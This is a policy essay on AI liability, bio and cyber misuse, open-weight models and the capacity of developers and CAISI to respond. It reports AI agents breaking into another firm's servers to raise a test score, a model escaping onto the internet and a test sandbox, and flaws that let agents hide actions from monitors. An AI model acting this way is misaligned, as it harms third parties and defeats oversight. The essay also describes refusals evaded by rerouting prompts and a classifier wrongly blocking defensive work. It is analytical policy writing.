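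Supporters say strict liability makes developers consider the risk that remains after they have been careful. Suppose a test is worth $2 million to a developer and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $300 million of damage to others, however careful the staff are. The expected damage is $3 million, so the test isn't worth running. A careful developer would still run it under negligence law, because it wouldn't have to pay for the damage, but would cancel it under strict liability, because it would expect to pay $3 million. Victims also wouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they can't see.

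Opponents say strict liability would discourage innovation. A commentary published by LawAI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for harm they cause, so a technology that does more good than harm should survive. That is true only if developers can charge for enough of the good. Suppose the same test also revealed software flaws, and fixing them saved the public $5 million. The total benefit would be $7 million, well above the expected damage, but the developer would still cancel the test because it would receive only $2 million.

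*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. It does so largely by helping to prove that the developer was careful, but under strict liability such proof would no longer be a defence.

Strict liability could also discourage developers from reporting incidents. A developer that discovers its agent in a foreign government's portal, and believes nobody else has noticed, would have a financial reason to keep quiet. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software vendor's website, says that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Lower fines for prompt reports seem sensible, provided that victims can still claim their losses and that the penalty for concealment exceeds the penalty for the original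 harm.

The model bill would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because the break-in was nowhere near a catastrophe. For harms of that size, the comparison with human insiders suggests a more modest rule. An employer generally has to pay when an employee wrongs somebody in the course of the job, even if it hired and supervised that person carefully. Courts have not clearly extended this to software, but legislators could make a company pay whenever its AI agent does something that would be unlawful if an employee did it deliberately. An engineer who broke into another firm's servers to get a better test score would clearly be acting unlawfully, so OpenAI would owe Hugging Face its costs without a long argument about what the agents intended.

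Liability rules alone can't cover a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and, after a serious accident at any plant, contribute to a shared fund. Together these make roughly $16 billion available. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care how its rivals supervise their agents, and insurers would want to inspect developers before setting premiums.

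## Whether to stop non-state misuse at the developer or in society

Holding a developer liable for the actions of its own agents does not address people who use its models to commit crimes. To do serious harm with AI, a criminal, terrorist or lone attacker needs the intention, a capable model, the materials or targets, and the skill to carry out the attack. Different bodies can block each of these.

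| What the attacker needs | In a biological attack | In cybercrime | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A wish to start an epidemic or poison people | Usually a wish for money | Police and intelligence agencies, if they learn of the plan |
| A capable model | One that can plan laboratory work and correct mistakes | One that finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them | The developer, unless it has published the weights |
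| Materials or targets | DNA, cells and equipment | Computers with unrepaired flaws or weak passwords | Sellers of DNA; software makers and the owners of computers |
| Skill | Practice in a laboratory | Knowledge of hacking, much of which a model can supply | Hardly anyone, since ordinary courses teach it |

The chances of meeting these requirements multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who wants to start an epidemic has a one-in-ten chance each of getting useful help from a model, getting the materials, and managing the laboratory work. The overall chance is 1 in 1,000. If a developer publishes a model that helps everybody, the chance rises to 1 in 100. If DNA sellers then make the materials ten times harder to get, it falls back to 1 in 1,000. In reality the stages overlap, because a good model might also teach laboratory work or find a careless seller. But a defence in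 society can still make up for one that fails at the developer, and vice versa.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI can replace laboratory skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory to attempt tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help a novice, not how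 well the safeguards worked.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, particularly growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

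This is mildly reassuring about mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show that they were useless to a novice. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers also supplied the materials and simplified some steps, so even those who finished were far from making a weapon alone.

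Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its models were "approaching or exceeding expert performance at challenging scientific tasks", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. That is a company's account of its own product, and the 2025 models also did very well on written biology tests but failed to help many novices in the lab. Repeating the trial would be more informative than another written test.

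Trained scientists already have the skill that the novices lacked. The same Anthropic report described five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, though the company said it couldn't assert that they meant any harm (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). In one 30-day period, the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts. The report is poor evidence about terrorists, because one of the five cases involved a military research institute (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*). It also doesn't show what the newest models might add, because none of the cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models (Business Today, *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research*).

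### Criminals and state hackers

In cybercrime a model can supply much more of the skill, because the whole attack takes place on computers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. He threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In February 2026 Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with fairly limited skills had used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. The attackers relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and tended to move on when a target had better defences.

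State-sponsored groups have staff, money and protection from arrest, so their successes don't show what a gang could do. In November 2025 Anthropic attributed an AI-assisted campaign against about 30 organisations to a Chinese group of this kind. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. That case is harder to classify because the hackers may have been criminals or state employees.

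Anthropic claimed in its September report that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed hackers and individuals. The criminal cases support a weaker claim. In them, one person did the work of a team, but mostly by exploiting ordinary weaknesses that a competent criminal could have exploited without AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they showed that 2026 models can do more, but no criminal was directing them.

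No one knows how much extra crime the 2026 models have caused. Developers report only the misuse they catch, and they can't see what people do with downloaded models. Victims often can't tell whether a thief used AI.

### Control at the developer

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can refuse dangerous requests, check who its customers are, and reserve the most dangerous abilities for people it trusts. This lets a single company protect everyone at once, and adding a filter to one model is much easier than repairing the computers of a million possible victims. The developer may also notice an attack being prepared before the police do.

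One of the biological cases shows the value and limits of this. In May 2026, as Singh describes, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The request came through an intermediary that got round Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a prompt, the intermediary's software passed it to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities. The refusal stopped Claude from helping with the request but may have achieved little overall.

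Better customer checks would help only if they also applied to resellers, and if developers told one another which customers they had banned. Anthropic says it shares findings with other companies where appropriate. Requiring all developers to share them would be more dependable, and companies would no longer have to wonder whether antitrust law permits it.

Tiered access lets defenders use an ability before attackers get it. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, quotes the head of Glasswing as saying that within a few weeks the model had helped partners find "many thousands" of flaws that they estimated to be serious. The figure is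 Anthropic's own, and it counts flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed.

These controls also block legitimate users. When Hugging Face was investigating the attack on its systems, the safeguards on Anthropic's models misclassified its work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead (CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). A tier for trusted defenders would have solved this only if Hugging Face had already been enrolled. A small hospital or water company is even less likely to be enrolled.

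Somebody must also choose the trusted customers, and under the June order developers and the government do this together. In the spring, thezvi wrote that the Commerce Department was in practice deciding who could use Mythos. An official with that power could protect a friendly company's computers before a critic's.

### Defences in society

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, doubt that developers can do most of this work. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email, where the conversation doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. An email provider can judge much better if it sees the same message going to 10,000 strangers with a link to a fake bank. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be where attacks arrive, such as in email services.

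Such defences work against any model, including a stolen or foreign one, and against criminals who use no AI at all. Fist, Khan and colleagues include them in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for a similar reason. They want measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI develops more slowly than they fear. One of their seven areas for action is "resilience", society's ability to withstand and recover from disruption.

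The argument about email is weaker in biology. Millions of people have good reasons to ask for a persuasive email, but few need help making a virus more contagious, and a developer could ask those few to prove who they are. But the argument for defences in society doesn't depend on the one about email, because a determined customer can look for a less careful developer.

#### DNA orders

Building a virus from its genetic sequence usually requires buying synthetic DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on who may sell it to federally funded researchers. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal funds for life sciences must buy only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides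 (the letters of the genetic code), verify the customer, and report orders that cause concern. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will test the screening software, which will also report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that approved software has not cleared.

Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. But terrorists are unlikely to have federal research grants. The policy also doesn't cover private buyers, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening.

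Congress could extend the duty to screen to all gene-synthesis companies. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill in January that would have the Commerce Department require these companies to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A bipartisan House bill has a similar purpose, and major American suppliers support rules for the whole market. American rules might also spread abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

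AI can also weaken the screening. In a 2025 study led by Microsoft, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI design tools to redesign known toxins on a computer. Existing screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Somebody will have to keep repeating this test as the design tools improve.

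#### Software repairs

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the June order's clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon are in charge of it, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). AI companies, banks, utilities and other participants report the flaws they find. Engineers from government and industry then confirm which are real, decide which matter most and work on repairs. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that one aim is to stop several teams from looking for the same flaw. She also points out that volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that everyone depends on, and may have neither the time nor the money to secure it.

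Gold Eagle can't order a company to repair anything. At its launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the sensitive information it collected, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The second omission is serious because a list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to criminals. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Treasury secretary that a purely voluntary system would put the banks at risk (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought that the government had oversold Gold Eagle but that it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

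The order in which flaws are repaired could matter a good deal. Suppose AI tools find 5,000 serious flaws and the people who maintain the software can repair 200 a week. The work would take 25 weeks, so an attacker who got a similar tool after four months would still find about 1,500 flaws unrepaired. If the clearinghouse had put the worst flaws first, those 1,500 would do much less damage. Users would also have to install the repairs, which many are slow to do.

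#### Disease surveillance

Disease surveillance can't prevent an attack, but the sooner doctors know about an outbreak, the fewer people it is likely to reach. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) monitors for outbreaks with state and local health departments, partly by testing sewage. Most of these tests look for particular known germs. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unfamiliar one, but costs more. Surveillance would also help in a natural epidemic, so it is worth having even if no terrorist ever uses AI in an attack.

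#### Who holds each duty

| Defence | Who is responsible now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, customer checks and bans | Each developer | Banned customers can go to another developer or download a model |
| Early access for defenders | Developers, which select partners with the government | Small organisations may not get in |
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers; NIST tests their software | Buyers without federal money |
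| Coordinating software repairs | The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon, through Gold Eagle | No power to order a repair |
| Repairing software | Software makers and owners; CISA can give binding orders to federal civilian agencies | Companies and volunteers may lack staff |
| Disease surveillance | The CDC and health departments | Little routine searching for unknown germs |
| Arrests and prosecutions | The FBI and the Justice Department | Mostly after the harm |

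### Open-weight models

Developers could do most of the work of stopping misuse if every capable model stayed on their computers, but they can't enforce safeguards on a model once they have published its weights. People who expect open models to stay close to the frontier therefore tend to favour defences in society, while those who rely on developers tend to want limits on open release.

On 4 August 2026 White House officials told leading developers that the voluntary testing framework under the June order would not apply to open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed American press reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that officials might review an open model later if its abilities jumped. The exemption apparently still stood on 24 November, when a Reuters report in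 The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, mentioned no change to it and quoted the White House's "strong support" for open-weight models.

Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". Officials could defend the exemption by arguing that an open model that trails the frontier adds nothing new by that standard. But the ability may well be new to a criminal who could previously get it only from a company that monitored him. Testing before release is also more valuable for an open model, because the developer can't recall it afterwards. No American test, voluntary or mandatory, would reach a Chinese developer that chose to ignore it.

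#### The argument for open release

In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They accepted that the risks were real but argued that open models let more people find and repair flaws, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers' own. Hugging Face's experience supports the second point. Open models are also cheaper and make customers less dependent on a few companies. That independence may be the most important advantage for anyone who worries about one leader controlling the best AI.

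Nvidia's Jensen Huang has been the loudest advocate of open models, and his company sells chips to everyone who runs them. Amodei, who declined to sign, has the opposite commercial interest. He argues that a sufficiently capable open model could help people use public information to develop biological weapons, and he wants mandatory government reviews of open and closed models alike. Both men may be right. In cybersecurity, an open model probably does more good than harm if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities quickly. Protecting people from a biological weapon takes longer, because vaccines take months even when everything goes well. This is a reason to be stricter about models' biological abilities than about their hacking abilities.

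Developers can also try to publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material on hacking from the training data of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody has independently verified these scores. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering only slowed progress in hacking ability.

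Filtering may work better in biology, where dangerous material is easier to separate from the other knowledge a model needs. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed such material from the training data of fairly small models. The models still lacked the knowledge after a good deal of further training meant to restore it, though they could use dangerous information that a user supplied.

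The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that Congress give large developers the antitrust protection they want in order to cooperate on security, if they promise to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks. This would give American companies an alternative to Chinese models and add the test that the federal framework leaves out. But a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to approve each model in time, so the law would need to allow delays.

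### A window of four to seven months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best open models are about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, though the institute's estimate covers only cyber tasks. If these estimates are right, safeguards at closed developers give the public roughly that long to prepare for each new ability. Defenders who get early access under the June order would have thirty more days.

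That window is too short for the DNA policy to take full effect. Suppose a closed developer had released a model that could really guide a novice through making a virus on 5 November 2026, the day the White House issued the policy. A comparable open model would follow between early March and early June 2027. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, four to seven months too late, and even then it would not cover private buyers. Software makers could do better, since they can often fix an urgent flaw in days or weeks, but they might well not get through the long queue of less urgent flaws before the window closes.

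The estimate is an average and could mislead in a particular case. In July 2026 the British and American testing centres jointly examined Moonshot's earlier open model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one test, which measured whether a model could turn a known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That gap is large, but it can't be converted neatly into months. A low score also doesn't make a model harmless, since Kimi K3 broke out of one of the British institute's test environments.

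The window would close early if someone stole a closed model's weights or found a reliable way around its safeguards. It would stay open longer if developers of open models limited what they released. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its newest model before release. Both did so after signs that the Chinese government was worried. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft might also restrict the use abroad of models that officials consider "world-leading". If China adopts the rule and applies it to published weights, it could give American hospitals and software makers more time than any US government testing scheme that excludes open models.

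## Whether firms or agencies can do the work in time

Defenders can use a head start of four to seven months only if somebody spots the dangerous ability quickly and acts on it. Those responsible need to be competent enough to find and fix faults, independent enough to act when bosses or shareholders would rather they didn't, and fast enough to finish before the next model arrives. Both developers and government agencies had several chances to show these qualities in 2026.

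### What developers did when caution was expensive

In its first safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger and the matching safeguards weren't ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

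The executive had a point, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that the company had broken its word. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI later slowed down anyway. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It also held back its largest planned training run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI paused again in September, for 11 days, after another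 research model found a way onto the internet. That month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic announced a unilateral delay on 30 November, though in February it had refused to promise one. Amodei said the company would start pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, in January instead of November, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

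| What the developer did in 2026 | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|
| Anthropic kept its Mythos model off general sale from February to June | That customers could not buy it, but not how much of its lead Anthropic lost |
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held its largest run until 28 August | Nothing beyond OpenAI's word |
| Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August | Nothing beyond Anthropic's word |
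| OpenAI paused training and internal use of its best models for 11 days, until 1 October | Nothing beyond OpenAI's word |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether the model went on sale, but not what the tests found |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Little beyond Anthropic's word, though it also told investors |

The last row comes from a sceptical post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or can check when it begins. But the post also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Lying in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real.

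The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the company's delays "costly", and six weeks is a long time when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares because MSCI was adding them to its indexes. Anthropic had also released new versions of its two best models on 9 November, so it had new products to sell during the delay.

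Anthropic's proposals for the industry are stricter than its rules for itself. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Safety research is exempt from Anthropic's wait, and the company decides what counts as safety research. Amodei also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Unlike the 2023 pledge, this statement does not specify what would trigger a stop.

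Developers have the skill to find many of their own faults. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also aimed to build an automated system that could get round its filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself set the goal, built the system and judged the result.

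Outside reviewers still find faults that developers miss. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

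Evaluators with wide access could check claims like these, and both companies have promised such access. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff, and METR published an estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But thezvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has yet given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53. The state may therefore be unable to enforce promises that appear only in the company's better-known policy.

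Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, now that its models are reaching the framework's thresholds. The new rules may well be stricter, since OpenAI has already added safeguards during training that the old rules didn't require. But the framework's limits don't bind OpenAI if it can rewrite them just as its models reach them.

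### CAISI's money and directors

Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In the United States, CAISI is the obvious public body to add. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people rate the agency's technical staff among the best in Washington.

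Congress gives CAISI only $10 million a year. Twenty-five investigations like METR's of the Hugging Face attack, at about $400,000 each in computing credits, would use up that budget and leave nothing for salaries.

CAISI also struggles to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. Transformer reports that people attribute this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks". Nearly 16 weeks later, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found the post still vacant. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, was doing both jobs.

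In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. It may have made an exception for foreign models, because NIST later published the joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Publication matters because developers don't have to follow CAISI's advice, and a critical report is one of the few ways it can put pressure on them.

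Published tests would also make official reassurances easier to believe. In late November rumours spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were overblown. CNA reported that on 3 December the White House restated its view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may be right, but people outside the government have to take it on trust, much as they have to trust a developer's account of its own pause.

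Good testing has little effect if officials ignore it. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models a few days before the Commerce Department forced the suspension in June. Transformer found that the decision resulted from a struggle among officials and business leaders the president listened to, and that CAISI's tests had little influence on it.

### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer. The estimates probably differ because Transformer counts part of a federal loan, which brings CAISI's funding this year to about $15 million. By either estimate, the British institute has roughly $80 million to $90 million, and it has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

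The British institute's extra money and staff seem to produce results. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's reports on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the institute and none found by CAISI. This is a rough measure, since CAISI may have shared its findings privately. Legal powers don't explain the difference, because neither body can order a developer to do anything.

The comparison also helps in judging CAISI's informal line to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Even an independent body isn't much use if nobody in power listens to it, and British experience gives the second group some support. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, is also the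 prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and feeds its findings into regulation.

Britain's institute gained a large budget along with its influence, and its findings still reach the public. CAISI has so far moved closer to the president without getting either. An informal arrangement is also a poor way to gain influence, because outsiders can't tell who asked for a finding to change. If the White House wants regular briefings, it could put the arrangement in writing and let CAISI publish its conclusions too.

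CAISI may be too close to the companies as well. When the Commerce Department created it in 2025 from the US AI Safety Institute, NIST (2025) described it as "industry’s primary point of contact within the U.S. Government". Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous but aren't independent of industry influence. A milder version of this criticism applies to the British institute, because it also relies on developers to share their models voluntarily.

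### Months for models, years for laws

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR's best-known version uses tasks at which the model succeeds half the time, according to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic report. Anthropic estimated in 2026 that this length doubles roughly every four months, and the UK AI Security Institute found a similar rate for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Fist and colleagues give longer doubling times of seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity.

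If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table applies this formula to some delays in American policy and industry.

| Process | Time | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review under Trump's June order | Up to 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
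| The Super Intelligence Force's study | 120 days | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Start of most measures in the SAFE AI Act, after it passes | 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |

A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and nobody knows whether the trend will last another 18 months. The trend could also speed up, since METR's researchers think AI itself accounts for much of Anthropic's faster progress. Still, the figures suggest that a 30-day review is fast enough to be useful, though giving somebody the power to act on it takes longer.

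In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The European Union is a fair example of slow government. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

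A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that an American rule would take four to six years. This is only one person's guess, but the commenter usefully explained why it would take that long. After Congress creates an agency, it has to pass separate funding for it. The agency then has to hire people before it can start drafting rules, and drafting takes another 12 to 24 months of public consultation.

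Some laws take effect much faster. California's SB 53 did so about a year after it was introduced, mainly because it needed no new agency and required companies to publish documents that several of them already wrote. In June 2026 the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models without waiting for Congress, because it could use the export law. A government can move quickly if it already has the power and the staff, though in June the federal government made little use of its expert staff.

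Developers are faster still. OpenAI aims for its new monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by an agent. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they should pause the agent's work. No agency could respond that fast from outside the company. The monitoring is expensive, though, as OpenAI estimates that it uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it watches. A developer can also drop a promise within days, while a legislature usually needs months to repeal a law.

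### Building an agency that can keep up

Fist and his colleagues want the government to start preparing before it knows how fast AI will begin to automate AI research. They require each of their 23 recommendations to keep costs low and to avoid putting careful labs at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. One of their seven areas is "state capacity", the government's ability to understand and respond to this automation.

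An agency first needs information, and companies hold most of it. Fist and colleagues ask developers to voluntarily publish what drives their progress and how much of their research is now done by AI. They want Congress to require developers to disclose any incidents and how they manage the risks of this automation. One existing bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would cover models used only inside a company, including any that had shown, without prompting, that they could substantially speed up AI research.

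The government could then decide in advance which signs would justify slowing down. If those signs appeared, it would give companies reasons to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of AI they already have. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they argue that the country won't have the choice unless it prepares.

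The most direct way to strengthen CAISI is to give it more money and write its duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do both, but it would raise the budget to only $20 million because of a House limit on spending in new bills. Charlie Bullock told Transformer that this would let CAISI do much the same work "but maybe a little bit better". The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would authorise $100 million, slightly more than the British institute seems to have. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

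A law would also make CAISI harder to abolish. It has little protection now, and the Super Intelligence Force can't offer much more because, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the Force has no statutory authority either. Congress could also require CAISI to publish each assessment within a fixed time, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Otherwise, CAISI might not publish its findings even with ten times the funding.

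Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The Pentagon knows more about military uses, but it is a large customer for the models and would probably be even less willing to publish.

#### Hiring and pay

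More money won't help much if CAISI can't hire. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Salaries for most American civil servants are capped at about $200,000, well below what frontier developers pay researchers. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, so it can't match the labs either. It has recruited partly by offering early access to models and a say in policy, which CAISI would find hard to promise at the moment.

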